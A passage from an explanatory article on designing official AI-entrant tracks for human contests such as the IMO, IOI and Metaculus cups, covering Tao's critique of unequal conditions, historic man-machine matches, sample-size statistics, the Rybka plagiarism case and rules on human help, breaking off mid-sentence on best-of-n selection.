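# Designing official machine-entrant tracks for human competitions and prize challenges

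## What a machine track is and what its result can mean

A machine track is a part of a contest open to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with its own rules and usually its own ranking. The entrant is the whole system, meaning the model, the software around it, its tools and hardware, and any people who help. Chess programs have had their own tournaments since 1970. More recently, AI companies have turned to contests designed for people, above all the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly exam for school students. By 2020, Quanta Magazine reported, researchers already saw the IMO as an ideal proving ground for thinking machines.

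Organisers have several motives for admitting machine entrants. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, did so in 2025. According to IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), its president, Sun Teck Tan, told member countries that the aims were to measure the state of AI in competitive programming, encourage responsible development and foster collaboration between people and machines. He also listed the AI contest among new ideas for raising revenue, as the olympiad had lost a major sponsor and taken on OpenAI as a new one. Mexico and Canada asked what the companies were paying but got no figure, and New Zealand wanted a vote. In a straw poll, a solid majority of delegates were "mostly okay" with that year's event, on the understanding that this did not imply support for later ones.

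The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest in building and applying AI models, put more weight on teaching. IOAI (2026) described its new machine track, IOAI², as a public resource on how models solve problems, use tools and work within time limits. Each organisation could enter one model free, or two if it was a sponsor, and paid €25,000 for each further model. Even if an organiser excludes machines, any company can run its models on the problems once they are public and announce whatever it likes.

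### The kinds of event

IOAI² is a machine track in the full sense because models worked on tasks from the students' olympiad under separate rules and in a separate ranking. An exhibition match sets a machine against chosen human opponents, usually once, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. In an unofficial run, someone tries a model on published contest problems without the organiser's involvement. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, did this with the 2026 IMO questions, and GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that all four systems Das tried scored 42 out of 42. A prize challenge pays for reaching a stated score or for the best score on a stated task. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, for example, pays teams whose programs solve olympiad-style problems.

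The boundaries blur in practice. A prize challenge may run for months with thousands of teams, and a machine track may offer nothing but a certificate. The contests that appear in later sections fall out roughly like this:

| Contest | What is contested | Who runs it | Do people compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Six proof problems over two days | A different host country each year, under the IMO Board | Yes, school students |
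| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | Algorithmic programming | A host country with the IOI's committees | Yes, school students |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) | Algorithmic programming in teams | The ICPC Foundation with host universities | Yes, university students |
| International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) | Machine-learning tasks | A host country with the IOAI's board and committees | Yes, school students |
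| Computer chess and Go events | Games between programs | Bodies such as the International Computer Games Association, and volunteers | Rarely, in exhibition matches |
| RoboCup | Football and other tasks for robots | The RoboCup Federation | Only in exhibition games |
| ARC Prize | Abstract puzzles meant to be new to the solver | The ARC Prize Foundation | No, though human solvers supply a baseline |
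| AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO) | Olympiad-style problems with numerical answers | The trading firm XTX Markets, its funder, through Kaggle | No, people write the programs |
| Kaggle competitions | Prediction and other data-science tasks | Kaggle, a Google company | As builders of the models |

### What people want a score to prove

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, exactly the threshold for a gold medal, but their models were tested and graded differently. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the companies' descriptions in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. OpenAI's researchers reported two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet, and three former IMO medallists marked the proofs. Google had IMO coordinators, the official markers, grade its answers, and it had given its model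 a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on approaching IMO questions. Outsiders could not tell how much computation either company used. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods".

The most modest conclusion to draw from a machine-track result is that a system can do the task under stated conditions. To support it, someone has to write down the conditions and check them, the problems have to be new to the system, and the marking has to be competent. It also has to be clear which system earned the score. This is easy to get wrong because a model's result depends heavily on its harness (the software that gives it prompts and tools, runs several copies and picks the answers).

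Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before the 2025 exam. MathArena, a project that tests models on fresh competition problems, ran it and several other models on the exam. Riehl reports that five public models, including Gemini, failed to produce one completely correct solution. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, credits Gemini with solving one problem of medium difficulty. Epoch AI counted the best of four attempts, which may explain the difference. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then reached gold-medal level with the same model by adding carefully written prompts and a cycle of checking and repair. The model's results on this one exam therefore range from zero to five problems solved. A claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro can solve IMO problems is incomplete without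 a description of the harness, meaning the prompts and procedures used to run the model.

A comparison with humans requires more. People and machines have to face the same problems, with the same markers using the same scheme, and the limits on help have to constrain both in practice. Equal time is not enough, since a company can run as many machines as it can pay for during the four and a half hours. Organisers can also design a track that does not support the comparison at all, which is roughly what the IOAI did. It scaled each model's score against the best AI score on the task and ranked the entries by percentile among themselves. Models and students therefore each earned gold there by their standing within their own group. The organisers reserved for themselves any statement about how the two groups compare, "in bounded form".

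The claim that machines have improved since last time may be the hardest of the three to support, even though an annual contest produces a regular series of scores. Google's system scored 28 at the IMO in 2024 and its successor scored 35 in 2025, but the exam had changed. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of every IMO problem on a scale called MOHS. Epoch AI used his ratings to show that the 2025 paper was lopsided, with five problems at 25 or below and one at 50, a level only two other problems had reached since 2000. AlphaProof, Google's specialised 2024 system, had solved a problem rated 40. The 2025 paper had nothing between 25 and 50, so it did not test whether the new general-purpose models could solve a problem of that difficulty. In Epoch AI's reading, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do, and the advance was in reliability,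 since each model got one submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. The blogger sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer grader at that year's olympiad, thought in *IMO 2025* that an exact comparison between years was "essentially impossible" because the exam's content varies so much.

Conditions had also changed. The Himalaya Times (2025) carried an AFP report that Google's 2024 system needed two to three days of computation, while the 2025 model finished within the students' time limit. This is arguably a bigger improvement than the seven extra points, but the score does not reflect it. Entrants can also reach the maximum score. In 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese companies, both announced full marks at the IMO, as did Das for those four systems. When every entrant has 42, the score can no longer rank them or show the next year's progress, and any remaining differences are in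 time, cost and help.

### Tao's argument

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and an IMO gold medallist, made the best-known case against reading too much into such scores in a series of posts in July 2025. He argued that an AI tool's capability varies by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance it gets and with how its users report the results, although people tend to treat capability as a single quantity that puts a task either within reach or out of it. He used the human contest as an illustration. Each country sends up to six students and a team leader to the IMO. Each student gets four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, with pen and paper and no contact with anyone except to ask what a question means.

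Tao then imagined seven changes to the format, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints. In one, the students have several days for each question. In another, they still have four and a half hours, but the leader puts them into an expensive machine that makes months or years pass for them. Similarly, an AI company can let its system run longer, as Google did in 2024, or stay within the official time and use far more hardware.

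The leader might rewrite the questions beforehand in a form the students find easier. Systems that work in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, need the questions rewritten in Lean before they can start. Riehl notes that some entrants in 2025 needed this and still took days. The leader might also allow calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks and the internet, and a company can give its model similar tools. Or the leader might suggest promising approaches and step in when a student has spent too long on a hopeless one. Similarly, an engineer might write hints into the prompt, or watch a run and restart it when it stalls.

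The remaining changes concern the team. All six students could work on the same problem at once and share partial progress and dead ends. Google described its 2025 model similarly, as exploring several possible solutions in parallel and combining them. The six could instead work alone and hand their solutions to the leader, who submits the best one for each question and discards the rest. This is called best-of-n, and it is common. MathArena, for example, had each model produce 32 candidate solutions and judge them itself in a knockout. If no student has a satisfactory solution, the leader can withdraw the team without anyone learning that it took part. A company does the same when it tries a model on the problems, dislikes the result and publishes nothing.

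The students still write the solutions in every version, but a team that might not always win bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these versions. Tao concluded that one should be wary of simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and the human contestants, without a controlled test whose method the competing teams did not choose. He later added that he would not comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the competition, and that none of his remarks were aimed at a particular result.

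Mowshowitz accepted the objections as valid but thought they changed little. Most high-school students given nearly all of these advantages at once would still score zero, so a machine that scores 35 has done something remarkable whatever the details. And a system that can run many copies of itself can also do so outside the exam. This is a good argument that machines can do olympiad mathematics, but it doesn't settle the comparisons Tao was worried about. As Mowshowitz partly concedes, the details matter for ranking models against each other within a narrow band. Several systems now score full marks, so a contest's results fall within that band.

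### What the rules have to settle

Most of Tao's changes concern resources or human help. Resources include elapsed time, hardware, tools, and the number of copies and attempts. An organiser can cap them or, failing that, make entrants report them. IOAI expected each organisation to publish the time, the dollar cost and the amount of text its model processed, partly to separate models that tie on quality. IOAI's rules also allowed people to start the run, watch its output and restart a failed service, but not to solve, correct or edit anything.

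Prior knowledge of the problems hardly comes up in Tao's story, because students who sit a sealed exam are assumed not to have seen them. Nobody can assume this about a machine, because a model whose training data include the problems and their solutions may be recalling a proof instead of finding it, and the text may look the same either way. Huang and Yang could rule this out only for the models released before the competition; they also used GPT-5, which came out a few weeks after it. According to GMA Network, the organisers of the 2026 IMO withheld the problems from the technology firms until the students had finished, then required answers within a set time.

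sragavan99 wanted an arbiter outside the companies to set and publish the test conditions, and objected to firms calling their solutions "officially graded" when they had consulted one or two individual markers. Reporting is the only remedy for silent withdrawal, so registration before the contest, which the IOAI required, helps only if the organiser also publishes the list of those who registered. Even then, a track measures only the systems that are entered. When the results of another mathematics test for AI came out in June 2026, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician, told Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that he would have liked to see the three leading laboratories' internal models tested too, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

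## Choosing the event and the number of games or problems

An organiser can set a machine against one strong opponent or enter it in a contest alongside many people. A match is simple to stage and follow, but it compares the machine with only one person over a few days. In a large field, one person's poor performance has little effect on the result, though the machine's rank depends on who else took part. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events and earn points for accuracy, admits bots to its regular cups. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), one bot finished the spring 2026 cup in 33rd place against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also finished 33rd against the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, in the lower half. If the organiser does not decide beforehand which people count, the bot's maker can quote the more flattering figure.

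The best-known tests of machines against people have been matches, and organisers ran them under very different conditions.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played two six-game matches against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in Philadelphia in February 1996 and in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first 4–2 and lost the second 3.5–2.5. The 1997 match had a prize fund of $1.1 million, and Deep Blue used 512 special-purpose chess chips to examine about 200 million positions a second, twice as many as the year before (Schaeffer and Plaat, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, 1997). Each player had two hours for the first 40 moves, an hour for the next 20 and half an hour for the rest of the game.

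*A Blast from the past* (yergin, 2005), a post on a computer-chess forum, reproduces the 1997 rules. Rule 13 allowed IBM to replace any or all of the hardware or software during play, as long as it was not Kasparov's turn to move. The operator who moved the pieces could also resign, or offer or accept a draw, without consulting the program. According to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, chess experts and programmers altered the machine by hand between games.

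Kasparov knew little about Deep Blue. IBM had hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work full time on the program's chess knowledge, and the team prepared in secret while a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, toured the country playing exhibition games. Kasparov asked for the machine's earlier games against grandmasters but did not get them, according to the chess retailer House of Staunton's *Deep Blue vs. Kasparov*. By contrast, anyone could buy CDs with hundreds of thousands of grandmaster games. Kasparov therefore prepared to follow the usual advice for beating computers, which was to play slowly and wait for positional mistakes. He wrote afterwards that this worked perfectly in the first game but in none of the later ones.

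In the second game Deep Blue passed up an immediate gain for a quiet bishop move, and Kasparov could not believe a computer had found it. After game 3 he suggested that human players might have been making the machine's moves. He also complained that IBM would not give him printouts of the program's calculations, controlled the site, and had arranged the venue for the machine's convenience, though he conceded, "It's my fault. I accepted the conditions." Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team said he was livid at the suggestion of cheating. Computer-games researchers Schaeffer and Plaat found the move easy to explain. The program had spent about 15 minutes on it instead of the usual three, because its first choice looked worse the further it searched. They accepted that IBM was both playing the match and paying the officials, but noted that this had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

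Kasparov then demanded ten more games over 20 days, an independent organiser, and advance access to the records of ten Deep Blue games against a neutral opponent. IBM declined to play again, though it later put the logs of the 1997 match online. The logs came too late to help him prepare, and under rule 13 nobody could infer from the moves which version of the program had played them.

### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

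DeepMind's AlphaGo match in Seoul in March 2016 had five games. The company announced Chinese rules and two hours for each player, followed by three countdown periods of 60 seconds. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, said the match used Chinese rules because AlphaGo had trained under them for 18 months and could not switch quickly, according to *Baduk Champ to Face Off Against Proto-Artificial Intelligence* on the Korean entertainment site HanCinema. The program ran on Google's cloud servers in the United States, and DeepMind used one version for the whole match.

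Lee Sedol had little to study beyond the published games of an earlier version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. He learned during the match. After he won the fourth game, the Korean commentator Song Taegon said that Lee now seemed to read AlphaGo better, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2016). When only one side can adapt, the players' relative strength changes during the match, so the average result depends partly on how many games the organiser schedules. AlphaGo had won the match after three games, but the organisers continued to five. If they had stopped after the third, the score would have been 3–0, without Lee's win.

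According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Hassabis had no concrete plans for more matches or a public version as of the closing press conference. So outsiders could not add games to the sample.

### The Denou-sen and its changes of rule

Japan's Denou-sen matches put programs against professional players of shogi, a relative of chess in which a player can return captured pieces to the board. Dwango, an internet company, ran them with the support of the Japan Shogi Association. In the first, in January 2012, the program Bonkras beat the retired champion Kunio Yonenaga. The 2013 edition had five games with four hours a side, each between a different active professional and a different program. The programs won three, drew one and lost one.

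In 2013 the organisers set no effective limit on hardware. The developers of GPS Shogi write in *現役プロ棋士に勝ち越したコンピュータ将棋* (2013), an article on the event, that they connected about 700 computers, most of them iMacs, to make their program as strong as they could. It beat Hiroyuki Miura, one of Japan's top players, who said afterwards that he would have prepared differently if he had known how strong it was.

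For 2014 the organisers changed the conditions in several ways:

- Every program ran on a single processor with six cores.
- Developers could not alter their programs after a qualifying tournament in November 2013.
- The professionals practised against those same programs before the matches in March and April.
- Each player had five hours, up from four.

The programs still won 4–1, and Takizawa, a pioneer of computer shogi, judged them close to the level of the top professionals. In 2015 the humans won 3–2.

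One of those wins shows how practice can change what a score means. Takuya Nagase beat the program Selene by declining to promote his bishop, a legal but very unusual choice that the program could not handle. *戦略的状況において事前情報はプレーヤーの行動に影響を及ぼすか* (Yano, 2017), a Japanese student thesis, counts this among several attempts by professionals to provoke errors and treats it as avoiding a proper contest. Nagase had said he wanted to skip the middle game, where the program was strongest. But a program that mishandles a legal move has a real defect, and an opponent who can practice against it will find it. Still, the win is almost no evidence of how well Selene otherwise played shogi.

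Yano suspected that professionals also play worse because they know they are facing a machine, and tested the idea on students with a simplified poker game. Twenty-four people played each other and 20 played a program, for 50 rounds each. When players in the second seat held the weaker card, they called a bet 71.5% of the time against a person and 43.0% against the program, where the theoretically best rate was 75%. In the first seat the difference was small, 60.2% versus 57.0%. The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of facing a computer, because only the people facing the program had read that it was hard to outwit, and only ten of them sat in the second seat. But it suggests that what an organiser tells the human beforehand can shift the result.

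In 2017 the holder of the Meijin, one of shogi's most prestigious titles, lost to a program. Each side had five hours. The professional Kazuki Kimura explained in *人工知能について思うこと*, a lecture on AI, that three hours seemed a little short and six would have tired the human.

### What five or six games can establish

Chess players measure strength with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the formula for the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, is

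E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 points to 0.91. A score of E implies a lead of d = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

In 1997 Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, or 0.583 a game, which implies a lead of 58 Elo points. The standard error measures how far chance could have moved that score. It is the standard deviation of the six results (two wins, one loss, three draws), 0.34, divided by the square root of six, which gives 0.14. The usual 95% range is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from 0.31 to 0.86, or from about −140 to +310 in Elo. Kasparov was rated 2820, so the match is compatible with a machine rated 2680, an ordinary strong grandmaster, and with one rated 3130, far above any person who has ever played.

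AlphaGo's four wins in five games imply a lead of 241 Elo points, but the same shortcut fails here because it puts the upper end of the range above a 100% score. An exact calculation using the binomial distribution, which describes repeated win-or-lose trials, gives a range from about −160 to +920.

| Match | Machine's score | Implied Elo lead over the human | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 2 of 6 | −120 | −580 to +90 |
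| Deep Blue, 1997 | 3.5 of 6 | +58 | −140 to +310 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 4 of 5 | +241 | −160 to +920 |

All three ranges include zero, so none of these matches on its own proves that either side was stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of scoring 3.5 or better over six games. In Go, a player has a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five against an equal opponent. In the 1997 match, Kasparov also resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, as analysts on the internet soon discovered. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

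The ranges also assume that every game is an independent trial between the same two players. Deep Blue's staff could change the machine between games, and Kasparov wrote that the second game had left a scar that spoiled his concentration afterwards. The 1996 and 1997 matches can't be pooled into one 12-game match either, because the later machine was twice as fast and had better chess knowledge. The two scores are too close even to show that Deep Blue had improved. Schaeffer and Plaat concluded that it had because the 1997 machine's moves contained fewer and less serious errors.

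They still would not call Deep Blue better than the best humans. They thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and pointed out that IBM had paid to play the champion instead of qualifying against other grandmasters. Anatoly Karpov's positional style, for example, might have given the machine trouble. Even a hundred games against Kasparov would not answer this objection, because it calls for a wider set of opponents. The Denou-sen had five professionals a year, but it also had five programs, so each pairing played only one game. Having one program play all five professionals would have measured that program better.

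AlphaGo's later games settled whether it was stronger than top human players. According to Wikipedia, several versions of the program played 74 official games, and Lee Sedol's was the only human win.

### Problems as opponents

Like a match with few games, an exam with six problems is a small sample. Its problems may also be too easy or too hard to measure a system's ability well. If a problem is treated as an opponent with its own strength, the Elo formula can describe the chance that a solver beats it. Psychologists who design tests use an equivalent formula, called the Rasch model. If the solver's chance of success is p, the information that the problem gives about the solver's ability is proportional to p × (1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, and falls to a third of the maximum at p = 0.91 and about a twenty-fifth at p = 0.99. A sheet of 25 problems that a system solves 99% of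 the time therefore gives about as much information as one problem that it solves half the time. Problems that it almost never solves are equally uninformative.

The 2025 IMO had mostly problems at the extremes of difficulty. Evan Chen's MOHS difficulty ratings for problems 1 to 6 were 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Epoch AI argued that the first five were already within reach of AI systems, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had by May solved a problem rated 30 from that year's US olympiad. Solving those five was therefore not very informative. Failing the sixth was not very informative either, because solving it would have taken a very large jump in ability, and no AI system even found its correct numerical answer.

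MOHS also rates difficulty for people, which differs from difficulty for machines. Problem 1 was the easiest on the paper for students, who need one geometric insight to solve it. No public model solved it in MathArena's test, and the OpenAI and Google systems used paragraphs of algebra for a step that takes one sentence in Chen's solution. Problem 3, the hardest those two systems solved, can be solved by substituting the obvious values. AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 but failed one rated 35 that, in Epoch AI's view, requires something like creativity. An organiser who wants to place machines on a scale should therefore test the problems on a few older models, in a setting where the problems cannot leak, as well as asking a coach.

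Full marks, which several systems earned at the IMO in 2026, give only a lower limit on ability. This is called the ceiling effect. Suppose one system solves any given IMO problem 99% of the time and another 90% of the time. The first will produce a perfect paper 94% of the time and the second 53%, so in half of all years both will score the full 42 points. Yet the weaker system fails ten times as often, which matters to anyone relying on its proofs.

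Human opponents can also become too weak to measure a program's progress. According to Yano, no professional beat a program in the Denou-sen after 2015. Another match would have shown only that the program was still ahead. Developers who want to measure progress in chess or shogi now play engines against each other.

### Metaculus's bots and professionals

Metaculus also runs tournaments for forecasting bots, with paid human forecasters as the benchmark. These come much closer to a properly sized experiment than any of the matches. In the fifth, which ran from January to April 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals with strong records answered 99 of these questions, which the organisers drew at random from each week's list, with some scheduling constraints.

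Bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, so they could not copy them. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half, so neither side had much later news than the other. To form a bot team, Metaculus ranked the bots on the 198 questions that the professionals had not answered and took the top ten. If it had chosen them on the shared questions, it would have picked some bots that were lucky there and then counted the same luck as skill.

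The organisers scored each shared question by dividing the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome by the professionals' probability, then multiplying the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A negative average means that the professionals were more accurate. The average rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% range −4.87 to 2.37). The bots therefore went from giving the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did to giving it roughly 1% less.

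Metaculus says this is not a tie, because 99 questions are too few to establish that the difference is zero. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. In a ranking of individuals, nine of the ten professionals placed above every bot, and two bots placed narrowly above the tenth.

Earlier tournaments show that a short series can easily mislead. In late 2024 the bots' score rose from −11.3 to −8.9 on 122 shared questions, and the headline of Metaculus's report said that bots were closing the gap, though the change was not statistically significant. The next quarter the score fell to −17.7, and Wilson and Bash (2025) announced in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* that the professionals had crushed the bots. The uncertainty ranges for the three quarters overlapped heavily, so the true gap may not have changed. By contrast, the range for the improved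 2026 score does not overlap with that of the previous tournament.

### Picking a number

An organiser has to start from the smallest difference that would change anyone's conclusion. The next step is to guess how much single results vary. The number of games or questions then follows from the standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many games. For two players of about equal strength, the Elo formula gives these figures:

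| Wanted precision (95% range) | Games needed if none are drawn | Games needed if half are drawn |
|---|---|---|
| ±200 Elo points | 15 | 8 |
| ±100 Elo points | 49 | 25 |
| ±50 Elo points | 188 | 94 |

At Deep Blue's rate of scoring, about 65 games would have been enough for the range of the rating difference to exclude zero. The 1997 match fitted six games into nine days. At that pace, 65 games would have taken more than three months, long enough for Kasparov's play to change. The ten games he proposed would have left an uncertainty of about 160 rating points either way. The main argument against using a match for measurement is that one person cannot play enough games, and speeding up the games to fit more in favours the machine.

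Questions are easier to add than games, but they can run out as well. Judging by the spread of scores in the spring 2026 forecasting tournament, Metaculus would have needed about 800 shared questions, eight times as many as it had, to confirm a gap as small as 1.25 points. Most organisers would do better to say that they can't confirm a gap that small. Giving both sides identical questions, as Metaculus does, helps more than adding questions, because a hard question then lowers both scores equally and only the difference between them counts.

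The organiser should fix the number of games or problems in advance and use all of them, because stopping when the entrant they favour is ahead, or adding games when it is behind, biases the result towards it.

Extra problems for machines are worthwhile when earlier models already solve nearly everything on the paper, or when there is a wide gap between the hardest problem they solve and the next one up. In 2025 the useful additions would have been problems rated from 30 to 45. Comparing reliability takes many more problems, but they need not be harder. Testing two systems on about 100 problems each gives a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between a 90% success rate and a 99% one.

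No student could sit such a paper, so the extra problems have to be for machines only and scored separately. The comparison with people then rests on the problems that both attempted. The IMO already has extra problems available, because its organisers choose the six it uses from a confidential shortlist of about 30. However, countries use the remaining problems to train and select their next teams, and would have to trust the companies to keep them secret. Keeping only the problems that today's best model fails would make the paper harder, but it would also penalise that model more than its rivals, since some of its failures would have been bad luck.

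## Defining the entrant and the human help it may have

A company or model name is not enough to identify what earned a score. Huang and Yang, who were outside Google, combined its model with their own prompts and checking procedure in their gold-medal run on the 2025 IMO problems. IBM's team altered Deep Blue's program between games of the 1997 match, but the name stayed the same.

An organiser can avoid this with a definition that contains a list and a date. The list covers everything that contributes to the answers, including the people. The date is the moment the problems open, after which nobody may change anything on the list without permission. As a rule, it might read:

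> An entrant consists of the named version of each model; the software, prompts, tools, data and hardware that produce the answers; and every person who acts on any of these between the opening of the problems and the last submission. During that time, nobody may change any part of the entrant except as the rules on human help allow.

Rules on borrowed code need careful wording. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which runs the World Computer Chess Championship, used to make developers name the programmers whose code they had borrowed "in the application details". In 2006 the programmers of Lion++ credited Fabien Letouzey in comments in their code, because they thought "application" meant the program rather than the entry form. The ICGA excluded Lion++ after four rounds as unoriginal work but later accepted the team with a different program, according to *Plagiarism in Game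 Programming Competitions* by van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues.

### The Rybka case

The ICGA's hardest case was also about borrowed code. Rybka, a chess program by Vasik Rajlich, won the world computer championship every year from 2007 to 2010. The ICGA's Rule 2 required each program to be "the original work of the entering developers". Anyone whose code included or derived from other people's game-playing code had to name the source on the entry form. In March 2011 a group of chess programmers complained that Rybka derived from Fruit, whose source code Letouzey had published after finishing second with it in 2005.

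The ICGA appointed a panel, which had to work backwards from the released programs because it did not have Rybka's source code. Van den Herik and colleagues report that the investigators concluded that nearly all of Rybka's evaluation function, which judges how good a position is, came from Fruit. They also found that an earlier version contained hundreds of lines from Crafty, another open program, including obsolete code that its author had left in by accident. Rybka's rating had risen from about 2064 to 2919 in little over a year, when they would have expected a gain of 50 to 100 points at most. All 16 panel members who voted found Rajlich guilty, including Ken Thompson, co-author of Unix and a former computer chess champion.

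In June 2011, the ICGA's president announced in *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships* (Levy, 2011) that the association was annulling Rybka's titles, demanding the trophies and prize money back, and banning Rajlich for life. The ICGA had repeatedly invited Rajlich to defend himself, but he offered little more than a denial.

The fullest defence came from Søren Riis, a computer scientist in London and a moderator of Rybka's online forum. Riis (2012), in *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part four)*, pointed out that the investigators had themselves written the "Rybka" code that the panel's report printed beside near-identical code from Fruit. Their version calculated the same numbers as the released program, but they had made it resemble Fruit as closely as they could. Many different source texts can produce the same working program, so the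 comparison cannot prove that Rajlich copied any text.

Riis is right about that, but Rule 2 also covered derived code, and Rajlich had said publicly that he went through Fruit's source "forwards and backwards and took many things". Rajlich maintained that these were ideas, which chess programmers have always shared. Letouzey, writing about another program that resembled Fruit, said it was normal to take a couple of ideas but described that program as a complete rewrite in different words. The ICGA had never specified how much borrowing a developer had to declare. There is strong evidence of an undeclared debt to Fruit, but weaker evidence of literal copying.

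Riis also objected that Rajlich's competitors sat on the panel and voted, and that the 16 votes came from fewer than half of its 34 members. Van den Herik and colleagues, who include Levy, answered that voting was voluntary, that the ICGA had invited Rajlich and his supporters to join, and that a rival's complaint can still be true. Another weakness is that the panel examined Rybka versions only up to 2.3.2a, and mainly one from December 2005, while the penalties ran to 2010. A participant in the Open-Chess discussion *Rybka disqualified and banned from WCCC* thought the verdict on the later years might have been different if Rajlich had replied that a colleague had rewritten the evaluation for Rybka 3.

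Rajlich and a supporter, Chris Whittington, took the case to the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation. The commission found that the life ban had no clear basis in the ICGA's statutes and that Rajlich had lacked sufficient procedural guarantees. It gave the ICGA a warning, according to Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka* (2015). It left the disqualification alone because it considered interpreting a tournament rule to be the ICGA's business, as posters discuss in the forum thread *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*.

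By 2013 the ICGA had rewritten Rule 2 to let developers use other people's code, provided they have the legal right to use it and declare it. Developers must give the tournament director their code and a working copy of the program on demand, and keep the source code for at least a year after the event. This disclosure rule suits AI tracks much better than a demand for originality, because many entrants build on a model that someone else trained. Before entries open, the organiser should also set the maximum penalty and appoint adjudicators who are not competing.

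### Help before and during the run

Most of the kinds of help that Tao imagined a team leader giving students have counterparts in how people run AI systems. An organiser has to decide on each one separately.

Entrants will tune their systems on past papers whatever the rules, because past problems and their solutions are on the web and in the data that developers train models on. The organiser should allow this, since students also practise on past papers, but should make entrants declare it, because tuning affects what readers can conclude from the score. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes training a small language model, Nemotron-3-Nano, on 22,000 selected programming problems, which raised its score on the 2025 IOI problems from 130 to 291. A much larger model in the same family, adapted for the contest, then attempted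 the 2026 problems during the olympiad and scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. A general-purpose model of the same size might do much worse.

Entrants should be able to change their prompts until the problems are released, but not afterwards. Someone who has read a problem can put its key idea into the prompt, perhaps without meaning to, whereas a prompt written before the contest can contain only general advice. Choosing from a set of ready-made prompts after reading the problem also helps the system, though less. An engineer who uses the geometry prompt for problem 4 has classified the problem for the system. The organiser should also collect the full text of the prompts. Google briefly mentioned giving its 2025 IMO model general hints, but outsiders can't judge from that how general they were.

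Some systems can't read a question in the form students receive. Someone may have to describe a diagram in words or rewrite the problem in Lean, as people did by hand for Google's system in 2024. This can give away part of the solution. Many olympiad problems ask for all the numbers with some property and a proof that there are no others, and a formal version can easily include the answer. The simplest rule is that the system must work from the official text and do any translation itself. If the organiser wants to admit systems that can't, one person with no stake in any entrant should write a single version for all of them, with the answer left blank, and the organiser should publish it afterwards. An organiser who lets entrants write their own translations should require them to submit the translations and rank these entrants separately.

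Long runs sometimes stall because a server fails or a model stops before it has finished. If the organiser bans restarts, the score depends partly on luck with the equipment. But an engineer who restarts a run because its reasoning looks hopeless is choosing among attempts. The organiser should therefore permit restarts only for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, such as a lost connection or a fixed number of minutes without output, and require a log of each one. Software can also make the decision instead of people. In Vals AI's tests on IOI problems, if a model uses its whole allowance for one response on reasoning and writes no code, the harness lets it continue in the next step. The model continues from its saved reasoning if the provider returns it, and otherwise gets an instruction to work in smaller steps. Vals AI applies this procedure to every model and includes the extra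 reasoning in the reported cost.

Nobody should correct the machine's answers. A small repair can gain many marks, because the missing line may be the hard part of the proof, and a marker can't tell afterwards who supplied it. Even cosmetic changes cause trouble, since someone has to decide which changes are cosmetic. If answers need converting to another format, the entrant can write a script before the contest and run every answer through it.

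### Choosing among answers

Choosing among answers is harder to regulate because both people and systems do it, and because it can have a very large effect. Suppose a system solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a perfect selector finds a correct answer whenever there is one. The chance of success after n attempts is

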